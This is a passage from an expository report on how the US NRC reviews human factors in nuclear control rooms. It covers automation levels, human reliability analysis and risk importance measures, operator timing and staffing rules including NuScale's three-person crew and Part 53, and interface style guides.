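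A 2009 study at the same Norwegian laboratory came closer to that situation. Automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers found 17 occasions when a crew had probably lost track of events. After experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study didn't include a less automated version for comparison, so it can't show whether those crews would have done better with more to do.

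The trade-off appeared again in a recent experiment where the automation did fail. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the system highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half it moved the aircraft apart automatically. Both systems missed 6 of the 30 conflicts (20%). The students whose system only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster. But plant automation should fail far less often, and licensed operators have much more training than these students.

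Operation by consent may be a reasonable compromise. In the Idaho experiment, participants at the intermediate level handled faults almost as well as those using manual control, but gained little in routine work. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task and found the best combined effectiveness with "consensual operation" and high automation. A reviewer would still need separate results for routine work and for failures, because a good overall score can hide a bad result in one of them.

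These experiments give reviewers good reason to ask how a crew will cope when automation fails, but no one can use them to predict the answer from the level of automation alone.

### How far the NRC's criteria answer the objection

Suppose an operating plant replaces feedwater control shared by operators and automation with a controller that runs by exception. The new controller holds the water level steadier than a person can, so the change seems to be an improvement when that function is considered alone. The NRC's criteria also require the applicant to consider the work of monitoring and taking over from the controller, and to examine how the change affects the operators' other responsibilities. If the controller combines systems that operators used to run separately, the applicant must analyse any new functions that result. The applicant must also examine shared power supplies or data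 links, which operators may need to understand when they diagnose a fault.

This largely answers Bainbridge's complaint that designers leave operators with an unplanned set of leftover tasks. It answers less well her claim that people can't do some of those tasks at all. The allocation criteria don't limit how long someone can watch a screen where little changes, or specify how recently an operator must have practised taking over. An applicant could write "operator monitors feedwater controller" and appear to have addressed the problem.

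A demanding reviewer would ask how the operator would discover that the controller was compensating for a leak, how much time would then remain, and when the operator last controlled feedwater by hand. The applicant might answer the first question with a display that compares the flow of water pumped towards the steam generators with the flow of steam leaving them, since a leak would make the two differ. To answer the last question, the applicant would need a plan for regular simulator practice, which is part of the review's training element.

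Dekker and Woods's objection is harder to answer, because nobody can fully predict by analysis alone how people will change their habits around a new machine. For example, operators might stop checking the water level after the controller has worked correctly for two years. The NRC requires applicants to revise the allocation as the design develops and the plant operates, but its method still begins with the comparison of human and machine strengths that Dekker and Woods reject.

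Simulator tests can reveal some of these problems before the plant opens if some scenarios include automation failures. But the first crews may do well partly because they learned to run older plants by hand. Bainbridge warned that later operators can't be expected to have those skills, so a test with today's operators may overstate how well their successors would cope.

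## Finding the actions that matter and analysing the tasks

Once the applicant has decided which functions people will perform, it has to work out what those people will need. A plant involves far more tasks than anyone could study in depth, so the applicant concentrates on the operator actions that matter most for safety. Revision 3 covers these important human actions in its sixth element and task analysis in its fourth, but in practice the applicant needs a first list of important actions before it can finish choosing which tasks to analyse.

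### Two routes to the list

The applicant finds some important actions using its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). One accident in the PRA might start with a broken pipe and end in a damaged core because a pump fails and an operator doesn't start the backup in time. In the part of the PRA called human reliability analysis (HRA), an analyst gives each possible operator failure a human error probability, such as 0.01 for an action that crews would fail once in 100 attempts. The applicant then selects the actions whose failure affects the risk most.

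The other route uses the accident analyses required for a licence rather than probability. In these, the applicant must show that the plant can withstand each of a set of accidents. In some cases the plant can do so only if an operator does something in time, and engineers then say that the analysis "credits" the action. The NRC treats every credited action as important, even if it matters little in the risk model.

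Digital controls can add actions to the list. If several safety channels run the same software, one fault could disable them all at once (a common cause failure). The applicant has to show how the plant would cope. If the plant relies on an operator to start a system by hand, that action is important too.

Each route can identify actions that the other misses. An action needed only in a very rare accident may barely affect the total risk, even though the safety case for that accident depends on it. But the risk model includes combinations of failures that the accident analyses may leave out.

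NRC risk specialists review how the applicant chose actions from the PRA, while the human factors staff check that the same actions appear in the human factors programme. The actions may be scattered across several tables in the application, which the NRC says has delayed reviews. For each action on the list, the applicant explains how the division of work, task analysis, interface, procedures and training will make errors less likely and easier to notice and correct. The applicant updates the list as the design develops and finalises it once the plant and interface designs are complete.

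### How analysts estimate human error

*Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082* (Boring, 2018) describes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' general process for HRA. Analysts form a team, learn how the plant works and add human actions to the risk model. They first give the actions deliberately high error probabilities and drop any that still make no difference to the results. For the rest, they study what would help or hinder the operators, calculate a more careful probability and update the model with it, allowing for chances to recover from the error. Finally, they check that the results are reasonable.

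Analysts differ most in how they do the calculation. By one estimate, there are more than 60 HRA methods. In many of them, the analyst starts with a base probability and adjusts it for "performance shaping factors" such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. In an invented example, a base of 0.01, multiplied by 5 for a confusing display and by 2 for stress, gives 0.1. In other methods, the analyst reads the probability from a curve that falls as operators have more time. A third approach is to write detailed stories of how a crew could go wrong and ask experts to judge how likely each one is.

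The 1997 version of the guide, which the NRC lists in the bibliography of Revision 3, left out dependence, in which one error makes later errors more likely, and errors of commission, in which operators do something they shouldn't. The 2017 revision covers both. Analysts find it easier to imagine someone skipping a step than to anticipate everything a person might do instead, but according to Boring, errors of commission are just as common as skipped steps. The worst mistake at Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency cooling water, was an error of commission.

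### Measuring how much an action matters

Analysts commonly use two measures of importance. Risk achievement worth (RAW) shows how much worse the risk would be if the action always failed:

RAW = core damage frequency if the action always fails ÷ current core damage frequency

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of the current risk that involves failure of the action:

FV = frequency of core damage from sequences that include the failure ÷ total core damage frequency

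In an invented example, a plant has a core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years. In the plant's risk model, one operator action has an error probability of 0.01. If the analyst changes this to 1, so that the action always fails, the core damage frequency rises to 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which gives a RAW of 4.

To find FV, let A be the core damage frequency from accidents that don't involve this failure, and B the frequency that the action would add if it always failed. Then:

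- A + 0.01B = 1 × 10⁻⁵
- A + B = 4 × 10⁻⁵

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.99B = 3 × 10⁻⁵, so B is about 3.03 × 10⁻⁵. At an error probability of 0.01, the failure contributes about 3.03 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 3% of the total, so FV is about 0.03.

Core damage would be four times as frequent if operators could no longer perform the action, so the applicant must make sure that they can. If operators never failed to perform it, the present risk would fall by only 3%, so improving their performance further would achieve little.

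NUREG-0711 doesn't set a numerical threshold for either measure. Risk analysts commonly treat an item as significant if its RAW is above 2 or its FV is above 0.005, and the invented action meets both criteria. A fixed RAW threshold has a weakness, because RAW is a ratio and doesn't show the absolute increase in risk. A RAW of 4 means an extra 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year at this plant, but only 3 × 10⁻⁷ at a plant that starts with a hundredth of the risk.

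When a licensee wants to change what operators do at an operating plant, NRC staff use thresholds from *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) that take account of the starting risk. The 2007 revision of this guidance was still the latest in August 2026. The NRC sorts actions into three levels. A Level I review covers most of the elements of NUREG-0711, and a Level II review is lighter. At Level III, staff usually only confirm that the action belongs at that level.

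On the RAW chart, the boundary between Levels I and II is based roughly on a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and the boundary between Levels II and III on 10⁻⁵. If these are frequencies when the action fails, the invented action, at 4 × 10⁻⁵, would be at Level II. The analyst also places the action on an FV chart and uses the stricter level. Staff can then move the action up or down a level for reasons the numbers don't reflect, such as a new type of display or a task that now needs more coordination.

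For a temporary change, the NRC multiplies the increase in risk by how long the change will last. Suppose a plant wants operators to stand in for a broken automatic system for 14 days, which raises the core damage frequency by 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The added risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 14/365, or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the boundary of 5 × 10⁻⁷ between low and medium risk. The NRC acknowledges that this calculation could allow a large increase in risk if the increase was brief enough.

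### Important actions that the numbers miss

Analysts can calculate the importance of an action only if it is in the model. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, warn that NUREG-1764 may miss actions that are critical to safety but have low frequency or importance values. Their examples include calibrating instruments and returning valves to their normal positions after a test. Such an error can stay hidden for weeks until an accident, when the plant needs the equipment. The closed emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island show how this can make an accident harder for operators to manage.

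Park and colleagues also report the opposite criticism, that NUREG-1764 gave far more cautious results than the other risk assessments in an NRC trial of a faster process for low-risk licence changes. So the method may overstate the importance of some actions while missing others, and making every threshold stricter or looser wouldn't solve both problems.

An analyst's modelling choices can also hide an action's importance. If the analyst cautiously assumes that operators will always fail, RAW is 1, its lowest possible value, because the calculation already includes the failure. The NRC tells reviewers not to dismiss such an action automatically. Splitting one job into several small actions can make each look unimportant, so analysts have to group dependent actions before calculating RAW and FV.

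The applicant's review of operating experience and its list of credited actions provide some protection against these problems. Task analysis provides more, because the applicant must also study tasks that aren't on the list of important actions.

### Choosing and describing the tasks

The applicant must analyse every important human action. It also selects other tasks from across the plant's operation, including start-up, normal running, shutdown and severe accidents. The selection has to cover:

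- tasks that could have bad consequences if someone did them wrong
- tasks that are new or very different from those at earlier plants
- supervising automation, noticing when it fails and taking over
- tasks with little time or a high workload, including paperwork that distracts operators from watching the plant
- maintenance, tests and inspections that matter for safety
- tasks that could injure the people doing them.

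The applicant has to explain the criteria it used to choose the tasks. A reviewer can then ask why it left out a task such as reopening valves after a pump test.

For each task, the analyst starts by writing a detailed narrative of what people have to do. One example is responding to a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam system and may escape to the outside air through a relief valve. The operators have to work out which steam generator is leaking, close the valves that connect it to the rest of the plant, and lower the reactor's pressure to reduce the leak.

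The NRC lists ten topics that the narrative should cover where they apply. For isolating the damaged steam generator, an analyst might record:

| Topic | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Radiation alarm on a steam line and alarm for falling pressuriser level |
| Information | Water level and radiation reading for each steam generator, and confirmation that each valve has closed |
| Decision-making | Compare the steam generators to decide which one is leaking |
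| Response | Close the steam and feedwater valves in the right order and within the time available |
| Teamwork and communication | One operator reads out the procedure while another works the valves |
| Workload | The same operators must also keep the core cool |
| Task support | Tube-rupture procedure, and tools for any valve that someone has to close by hand |
| Workplace factors | Route to that valve, and the lighting, heat and noise around it |
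| Situational and performance shaping factors | Stress, time pressure and a short-staffed shift |
| Hazards | Steam burns and radiation near the valve |

The analyst also records which tasks people must do in sequence, which they can do at the same time and which they do only under certain conditions. For each task, the applicant estimates the time and workload, how many people it requires and what they need to know. These estimates are the starting point for deciding on staff numbers. The "information" row becomes a list of readings that the interface has to provide.

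If a plant is replacing its control room, the analyst also looks at how operators have adapted the old one. A handwritten note taped beside a gauge suggests that operators need information that the gauge doesn't show. Experienced operators may also rely on cues nobody designed as aids, such as the position of a switch on a long panel. The new design should either provide the same help or remove the need for it.

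### Is there enough time?

The applicant must also show that operators would have enough time to carry out each important action. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave during the accident. To estimate the time needed, the applicant breaks the response into steps, both mental and physical, and assumes operators use only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work in that accident.

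Suppose an analysis of an invented plant shows that a relief valve will open 40 minutes after the rupture unless the operators isolate the damaged steam generator first.

| Item | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alarms | 1 |
| Diagnose the rupture and find the damaged steam generator | 9 |
| Change to the tube-rupture procedure | 4 |
| Isolate the steam generator | 6 |
| **Estimated time needed** | **20** |
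| Allowance for uncertainty | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** |
| **Margin left from the 40 minutes** | **15** |

The NRC's criteria don't specify how large the margin must be, but the applicant has to explain why it is adequate. One way to examine the margin is to consider which delays would use it up. Here, it would disappear if diagnosis took 24 minutes instead of 9. If someone had to close a valve by hand and took an extra 10 minutes to reach it, only 5 minutes would be left. The reviewer should also check when the timing starts. If the first alarm sounded three minutes after the tube broke, the table would leave out those three minutes.

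If the margin is too small, the applicant could add a clearer alarm, simplify the procedure, make the valve remotely operable or automate the isolation.

The 9 minutes for diagnosis is probably the least reliable number in the table. Applicants can base such estimates on interviews, experience at other plants, mock-ups, computer models or panels of experts. An expert who knows that the scenario is a tube rupture will find the diagnosis obvious, and a trainer may imagine a good crew performing at its best. The NRC therefore requires techniques to reduce bias when the estimates depend on judgement. For example, the applicant could collect each expert's estimate separately before any discussion, or time operators at a mock-up without telling them what has gone wrong.

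Computer models only partly solve this problem. *Applying Human-performance Models to Designing and Evaluating Nuclear Power Plants* (O'Hara, 2009) reviews models in which the analyst enters the tasks, their order and their likely duration, and the computer simulates the whole response. Some also add up the visual, auditory, mental and physical demands of simultaneous tasks to find peaks in workload. In one comparison with real crews, the predictions were good for accidents where operators could mostly follow procedures, but worse for one that required them to reason from their own knowledge of the plant. Diagnoses of this kind are also the hardest to estimate by other means.

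### Testing the predictions against real crews

Two large studies tested how well HRA teams could predict what crews would do. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews from a European plant handled accidents in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC and its partners had 13 teams of analysts predict the results without seeing them. All the teams received the same information about the crews, procedures and scenarios.

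In the US HRA Empirical Study, four crews used the training simulator at their own plant, and nine teams of analysts applied four HRA methods. At least two teams used each method or a close variant of it, so the NRC could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers, as they would for a real risk assessment.

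Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, report how many crews failed. These are some of the actions they tested:

| Study | Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| International | Close the backup valve for a leaking relief valve when the indicator wrongly shows the relief valve closed | 7 of 7 |
| International | The same action when the indicator shows it open | 0 of 7 |
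| International | Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator when a steam pipe has also broken and the radiation readings have failed | 7 of 14 |
| International | The same action without these complications | 1 of 14 |
| International | Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dry out, with two of three level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| International | The same action with working gauges | 0 of 10 |
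| US | Protect the coolant pumps' seals after a loss of cooling, during an electrical fault that sets off many other alarms | 4 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a ruptured steam generator and control its pressure within about 40 minutes, straight after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a ruptured steam generator and control its pressure within two to three hours, with no other problem | 0 of 3 |

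The NRC's summary of the international study differs on one point, reporting that all 14 crews isolated the steam generator in the simple case.

The relief-valve results repeat what happened at Three Mile Island. Seven crews had a correct indicator and seven had a false one, and all seven failures were among the crews with the false indicator. If the failures had fallen at random among the 14 crews, the chance of this result would be 1 in 3,432.

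These failure rates are much higher than one would expect in a real plant. The researchers made some scenarios unusually difficult and set strict deadlines, such as five minutes to order the backup valve closed. Several crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards. The samples are also too small to establish the low error probabilities that analysts usually assign to easy actions.

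However, for the tube-rupture scenarios in the international study, the predicted error probabilities for the same action differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even after the researchers removed the highest and lowest. For the loss of feedwater, the factor was about 10. Many teams underestimated the chance of error in the hardest actions. No method was consistently cautious, which undermines the practice of using a supposedly cautious method to decide which actions need no further study.

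The teams did better in the US study, and most ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) found in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that teams using the same method usually agreed to within a factor of about 10. But for the easiest action, the simple tube rupture, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of about 1,000. The analysts all thought the action was easy but disagreed widely about how often people fail at easy actions.

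Part of the disagreement came from the task analysis. Analysts broke the same action into different steps, included different parts of the procedure in their time estimates and made different allowances for distractions. In methods based on a time curve, a small difference in the estimated time could produce a large difference in the error probability. Some teams also reached similar numbers for different reasons. The reasons matter to a designer, who has to decide whether the crew needs better information to recognise the problem or a better panel to avoid pressing the wrong button.

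A crew can still face difficult decisions after choosing the right procedure, though many analysts assumed otherwise. The crews with stuck gauges were supposed to start feed and bleed when the level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators, but two gauges had stuck just above 12%. The crews were absorbed in trying to restore feedwater and didn't work out that the steam generators were emptying. In the invented timing table, the 4 minutes for changing procedure and the 6 for isolation could therefore include more decisions than the analyst expects.

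The same scenario also exposed a problem with how analysts treat dependence. They usually assume that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again. All seven crews that missed the first deadline started feed and bleed within 25 minutes of the steam generators drying out, probably because the worsening conditions gave them new evidence.

The US tube rupture that followed a loss of feedwater also shows a limit of the time test. The crews had about 40 minutes, the same as in the invented example, and three of the four failed. The flow of feedwater could hide the leak, and the usual radiation signals were missing at first. An applicant who analysed only a simple rupture could find a comfortable margin and miss the version in which most of these crews failed. A reviewer should therefore ask which complications the applicant considered, as well as whether the crew would have enough time.

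### What the disagreement does to the list

Analysts' estimates of error probability can differ by a factor of 100. How much this affects the choice of important actions depends on the measure used. The table shows the results for the invented action from earlier at three error probabilities, with everything else in the model unchanged.

| Error probability | Core damage frequency a year | RAW | FV |
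|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 | 0.24 |

RAW hardly changes, because its numerator uses a probability of 1 in place of the disputed estimate, but FV rises by a factor of nearly 80. With the optimistic estimate of 0.001, the action would fall below the common FV threshold of 0.005 but would still have a RAW well above 2. The NRC uses both measures partly because an error in the probability moves them in opposite directions, so it is less likely to remove an action from the list.

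An applicant can therefore use RAW to find important actions even if its error probabilities are rough, but should be much more careful about using FV, or the probabilities themselves, to argue that an action is reliable enough to need no further work. The NRC suggests recalculating the measures across the plausible range of error probabilities and interpreting the results cautiously, though this can't identify actions missing from the model.

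## Deciding how many operators are needed and how qualified

In the staffing and qualifications element, the applicant groups the tasks it has analysed into jobs and decides how many people each shift needs. For most US reactors, a regulation sets the minimum crew size. The applicant must either show that a crew of at least that size can do the work or make a case for a different number.

### The fixed minimum

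Before Three Mile Island, the NRC required only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). After the accident it decided that this was too few. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), which it published in 1983, a plant with one or two reactors must have at least these people on site during every shift:

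| Reactors operating | Plant with one reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two | – | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 3 senior operators, 4 operators |

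Everyone in the table holds an NRC licence. A person needs one to work the controls, which federal regulations define as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its nuclear reaction. A senior operator can also direct other licensed operators. The staff who open valves and start pumps around the plant don't need a licence.

The rule also requires a senior operator to be in the control room while a reactor is operating, and another licensed person to be at the controls of each reactor that contains fuel. A plant with one operating reactor needs four licensed people on site, but only two of them have to be in the control room at any moment.

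The plant also needs enough licensed staff to fill its shifts. The NRC's usual criterion is five shift rotations, so a plant with a minimum crew of four must employ at least 20 licensed people.

### Building jobs from tasks

An applicant usually starts with the regulation, the staffing of a predecessor plant and any goal its managers have set, such as a smaller crew. It then uses the task analysis estimates to assign each task to a position.

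The NRC also expects the applicant to check that people in each job can maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what their part of the plant is doing and is likely to do next. Teamwork matters too, because operators often check each other's actions. Giving one operator a task that used to occupy two may remove a check that nobody had listed as a task.

Two jobs can conflict even when each has a reasonable workload. The NRC gives the example of a senior operator who is supposed to keep an overview of the whole plant. If that person also has to work the controls or answer questions from outside the control room, they may lose that overview.

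Some duties take operators out of the control room. Suppose a plant with one reactor has the minimum crew of four when a fire in a pump room forces a shutdown. One operator belongs to the fire brigade and leaves. One of the senior operators starts carrying out the emergency plan and calling the authorities. Two people remain to carry out the shutdown procedure. If the task analysis assumed three, the applicant has to add someone to the shift or assign the firefighting to other staff.

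The applicant needs to analyse the minimum crew as well as the normal one, because the plant can legally run without the extra people a normal shift may include for tests and paperwork. The applicant should also consider the largest number of people likely to be in the control room, perhaps during refuelling or an emergency, because they need space and may interrupt the operators.

The first staffing number is provisional. Procedure writers may discover that an accident requires the crew to follow two procedures at once, or trainers may notice that crews struggle to coordinate. Limits on working hours can increase the number of people the plant has to employ. The qualifications needed can also change even if the number of operators doesn't. For example, a plant that replaces switches with software may need someone on shift who can troubleshoot the software and take over if it fails.

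### Asking for a different number

An applicant that wants fewer operators than the regulation requires must request an exemption. NRC reviewers judge the request using *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791), by Persensky, Szabo and colleagues (2005). They look for adequate assurance that the plant would be about as safe as one that complied with the regulation.

The review has eleven steps, many of which repeat work from NUREG-0711:

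1. Check that the request is complete.
2. Review how people and automation will run the plant (the "concept of operations").
3. Review the operating conditions the applicant has chosen to analyse, especially the most demanding ones.
4. Review operating experience.
5. Review the plant's functions and their allocation.
6. Review the task analysis.
7. Review the definition of each job.
8. Review the staffing plan, including shifts, substitutes and travel times.
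9. Review any additional data.
10. Review tests of the proposed crew.
11. Decide whether the plan is acceptable.

The tenth step is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because the applicant has to show in a simulator that crews of the proposed size can cope with a high workload.

A company can apply for the exemption only after it has an operating licence, by which time it has designed the control room and probably built it. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* describes ways to settle staffing levels earlier. A vendor can submit its evidence in a "topical report", which the NRC reviews once and later applicants can cite. The vendor can also ask the NRC to write a different staffing table into the rule that certifies its design. Plants that follow that table need no exemption. NuScale, the small-reactor vendor, used both methods.

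### NuScale's twelve reactors

NuScale designed a plant in which operators would run up to 12 small reactors, called modules, from one control room. The table in 50.54(m) has no entry for such a plant, and the separate rule on who must be at the controls would have required a licensed person for each module. In 2015 NuScale proposed a six-person crew of three senior operators and three operators.

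The company tested this crew in 2016 by having two crews work through three scenarios on a simulator. The NRC accepted the result and then included the six-person crew in its proposed rule certifying the design.

In June 2020, NuScale asked the NRC to approve a crew half the previous size, with two senior operators and one operator. One of the senior operators would be both shift manager and control room supervisor. The plan also eliminated the shift technical advisor, a post the NRC created after Three Mile Island so that someone with engineering training could give the crew independent advice during an accident.

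NuScale (2021) published the NRC's evaluation of this plan along with the plan itself. Two three-person crews went through three new scenarios:

- The first included damage to a reactor core that the crew could do nothing to prevent, which was meant to put them under stress.
- In the second, a serious event during low power or shutdown affected one module while other problems occurred at another.
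- The third affected all the modules at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand, though without time pressure.

The company added automation failures to some scenarios. The participants had taken part in an earlier test of the complete control room and then received 30 hours of simulator training. Only 3 of the 20 events in the test had appeared in that training.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
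| Tasks | Completed, except for one administrative task in one run, which had no time limit |
| Timed tasks | All completed within the limit |
| Average workload for each position, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 10 to 28 |
| Highest workload score | 80, for a supervisor's frustration in one scenario |
| Situation awareness | 90% to 100%, with an average of 97% |

The workload scores came from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding and frustrating their work was. NRC staff considered the score of 80 reasonable because it came from the scenario in which the crew couldn't save the core.

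Before the test, the three-person crews had also run the scenarios from 2016, which provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two crew sizes. They again finished every timed task within the limit. Their workload was generally similar to that of the six-person crews, and average situation awareness was 93% for both. NuScale had not strictly protected the old scenarios, so a participant could have looked them up, but both the company and the NRC thought this unlikely.

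The main test had only six runs, with two crews each completing three scenarios, which is little evidence about rare failures. All three operators were in the control room from the start of every run, although the plan says one of them may be anywhere on site. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the crew can also fall below three for up to two hours while the plant finds a replacement.

When the NRC asked about the operator who might be elsewhere, NuScale replied that the two people in the room would have plenty of time. The staff agreed because the plant's safety systems need no operator action in any accident the design must withstand. For rarer accidents, the risk assessment relies on only two operator actions, and one person can perform either from the control room.

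The case for three operators therefore depends more on how little the plant needs from them than on the results of six runs. The NRC made this explicit in its May 2021 approval, which allows a plant to use the plan only if its accident analyses rely on no operator action and it has no more than a few important human actions. Those actions must be easy to recognise and within one person's ability. Operators must be trained in subjects such as reactor physics and core damage. The finished control room must also keep the features that made the small crew workable, including displays that show the state of each module's safety functions at a glance.

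These conditions matter because NuScale was already planning to raise each module's output from the 50 megawatts represented in the simulator to 60. If the more powerful version needed an operator to act during an accident, the approval would no longer cover it without further analysis. Each plant must still apply for its own exemption or, if it uses the certified design, for permission to depart from the six-person crew.

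### Losing the independent advisor

NuScale originally gave the shift technical advisor 32 tasks. Most duplicated the control room supervisor's work, and the company reassigned the others. During the tests, NRC staff saw the remaining crew members do this work successfully. The staff also concluded that the second senior operator had enough time to advise the supervisor.

That operator can provide a second opinion, but a less independent one, because someone who has been working the controls may share the crew's mistaken idea of what is wrong. If every crew in a test understands the plant, the test can't show whether an outsider would have corrected a mistaken crew.

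*NuScale Topical Report* (2021) is a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the NRC. The committee supported the three-person crew but shared some of this concern. It called the plan a major departure from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding an independent engineer during the first start-up and the rise to full power, until the plant had experience of running several modules. It also warned that operators could become overconfident in the computer interface, and wanted drills to cover partial, confusing failures of the interface as well as complete ones. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a paper on the value of an independent advisor.

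### Staffing under Part 53

NuScale needed special permission because the NRC had written its staffing numbers for large reactors. 10 CFR Part 53, the optional framework for new plants, has no fixed staffing table. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes. In one class, called "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities, safety may depend on what people do in an accident. Operators and senior operators at these plants need individual licences, as at existing plants. The applicant proposes how many operators and senior operators the plant needs in each mode of operation and supports the number with human factors analyses. NRC staff review the proposal using a version of the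 eleven steps in NUREG-1791.

The other class is the "self-reliant-mitigation" facility. To qualify under the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a design has to meet five criteria:

- It meets the safety limits without relying on anyone to act in an accident.
- The risk assessment confirms this for the full set of events analysed.
- The allocation of functions leaves no function required for safety dependent on a credited human action.
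- Plausible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't plausibly require anyone to operate them by hand.
- The plant needs no important human actions as an extra layer of protection.

The fourth criterion requires more than showing that operators have nothing to do. A design would fail it if operators could wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island.

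Operators at these plants hold a general licence. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the NRC grants it automatically to anyone whose job may involve working the controls, as long as they follow the rules. It is valid only at the plants where the person works, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

The company takes over much of the checking. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires it to train operators, examine them at the start and retest them periodically. An operator who fails a retest must stop operating until they have had any necessary extra training and passed. The NRC approves the training and examinations in advance and can send someone to observe the tests.

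The NRC (2024) anticipated in a draft guide, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans*, that some designs might need no licensed operators. But under the final rule, in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, even a self-reliant plant needs enough generally licensed operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, and someone must always be responsible for the plant. The operators must be able to shut a reactor down immediately "from their location", so the control centre could be away from the plant.

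Part 53 also replaces the shift technical advisor with a requirement for "engineering expertise". Someone who knows the plant and has a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence must be available to help if the crew faces a situation that its procedures and training don't cover. The engineer can be off site and can serve several similar plants, if the applicant shows that the workload is manageable. NRC staff have previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes.

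### Fixed numbers or numbers from analysis

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that analysts can't foresee everything. An applicant can calculate the workload only for events it has thought of, and teams of experts have disagreed widely about how often crews will fail. An extra operator gives the crew some capacity to handle an event nobody analysed. An inspector can also check a fixed number by counting, while a staffing analysis involves hundreds of judgements, most of them made by a company that saves money if the crew is small. For example, with five shift rotations, cutting NuScale's crew from six to three reduces the minimum number of licensed staff from 30 to 15.

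But the numbers in 50.54(m) came from judgements too, and those judgements were about large reactors with the controls of the time. The NRC now says that the numbers could be too high or too low for a new design. A number that is too low is more worrying, because a company could comply with the table and still leave its operators with too much to do. But NuScale argued that if one operator can easily perform an action, adding more operators doesn't improve the chance of success. This is convincing for pressing the right button after a clear signal, but less convincing for working out what has gone wrong when the signals are misleading.

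The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a crew's mistake could do. An error in the staffing analysis does limited harm if the plant stays safe when its operators do nothing and they can't easily make matters worse. If safety depends on a correct diagnosis, the same error could be serious, and there is a stronger case for a minimum crew size that the applicant can't reduce. Part 53 uses a similar distinction to determine who needs an individual licence, but it sets no minimum crew size for plants that depend on their operators.

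Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the company must maintain the staffing in its NRC-approved plan until it has permanently shut the plant down and removed the fuel.

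## Designing the interface and checking it against the tasks

By this stage the applicant knows what people have to do, what information each task needs and how many people will be on shift. It uses those findings to design the screens, alarms and switches, then checks that they provide everything the tasks need and that people can use them. The NRC wants the applicant to settle details such as display formats during design rather than leave them to the final checks.

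### From task needs to screens

The analyst has recorded the range, precision, accuracy and units of each reading that a task requires. The staffing analysis adds the smallest and largest number of people who will use the room. Instrumentation engineers add further limits, since a designer can't display a temperature that no sensor measures.

The applicant then writes a "concept of use", which describes how the crew will work with the interface. It specifies whether operators will share one large workstation or sit at separate ones, what each person can see, what everyone can see and which controls will stay out in the plant. In the steam generator tube rupture described earlier, one operator reads out the procedure while another closes the valves. If only the second operator can see the valve positions, the first has to rely on the second's report. A shared screen would let both check the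 positions.

Designers arrange each panel around the job of the person using it, and group items by importance, frequency or order of use. The interface also has to work at the end of a long shift and in bad conditions, such as a loss of lighting. At a control station in the plant, an operator wearing protective gloves may struggle with small buttons.

### The style guide

Several designers and subcontractors may draw hundreds of displays for one control room. Without common rules, one might use red for an open valve and another for a fault. The applicant therefore writes a style guide for its own design, with rules that anyone can check by looking at a screen. The first precise rule below is the NRC's example, and the others are invented.

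| Too vague to check | Precise enough to check |
|---|---|
| Important alarms should stand out | Priority 1 alarms are red |
| Valve positions should be clear | The word OPEN or CLOSED appears beside every valve symbol |
| Related displays should look similar | Alarms appear at the top of every screen |

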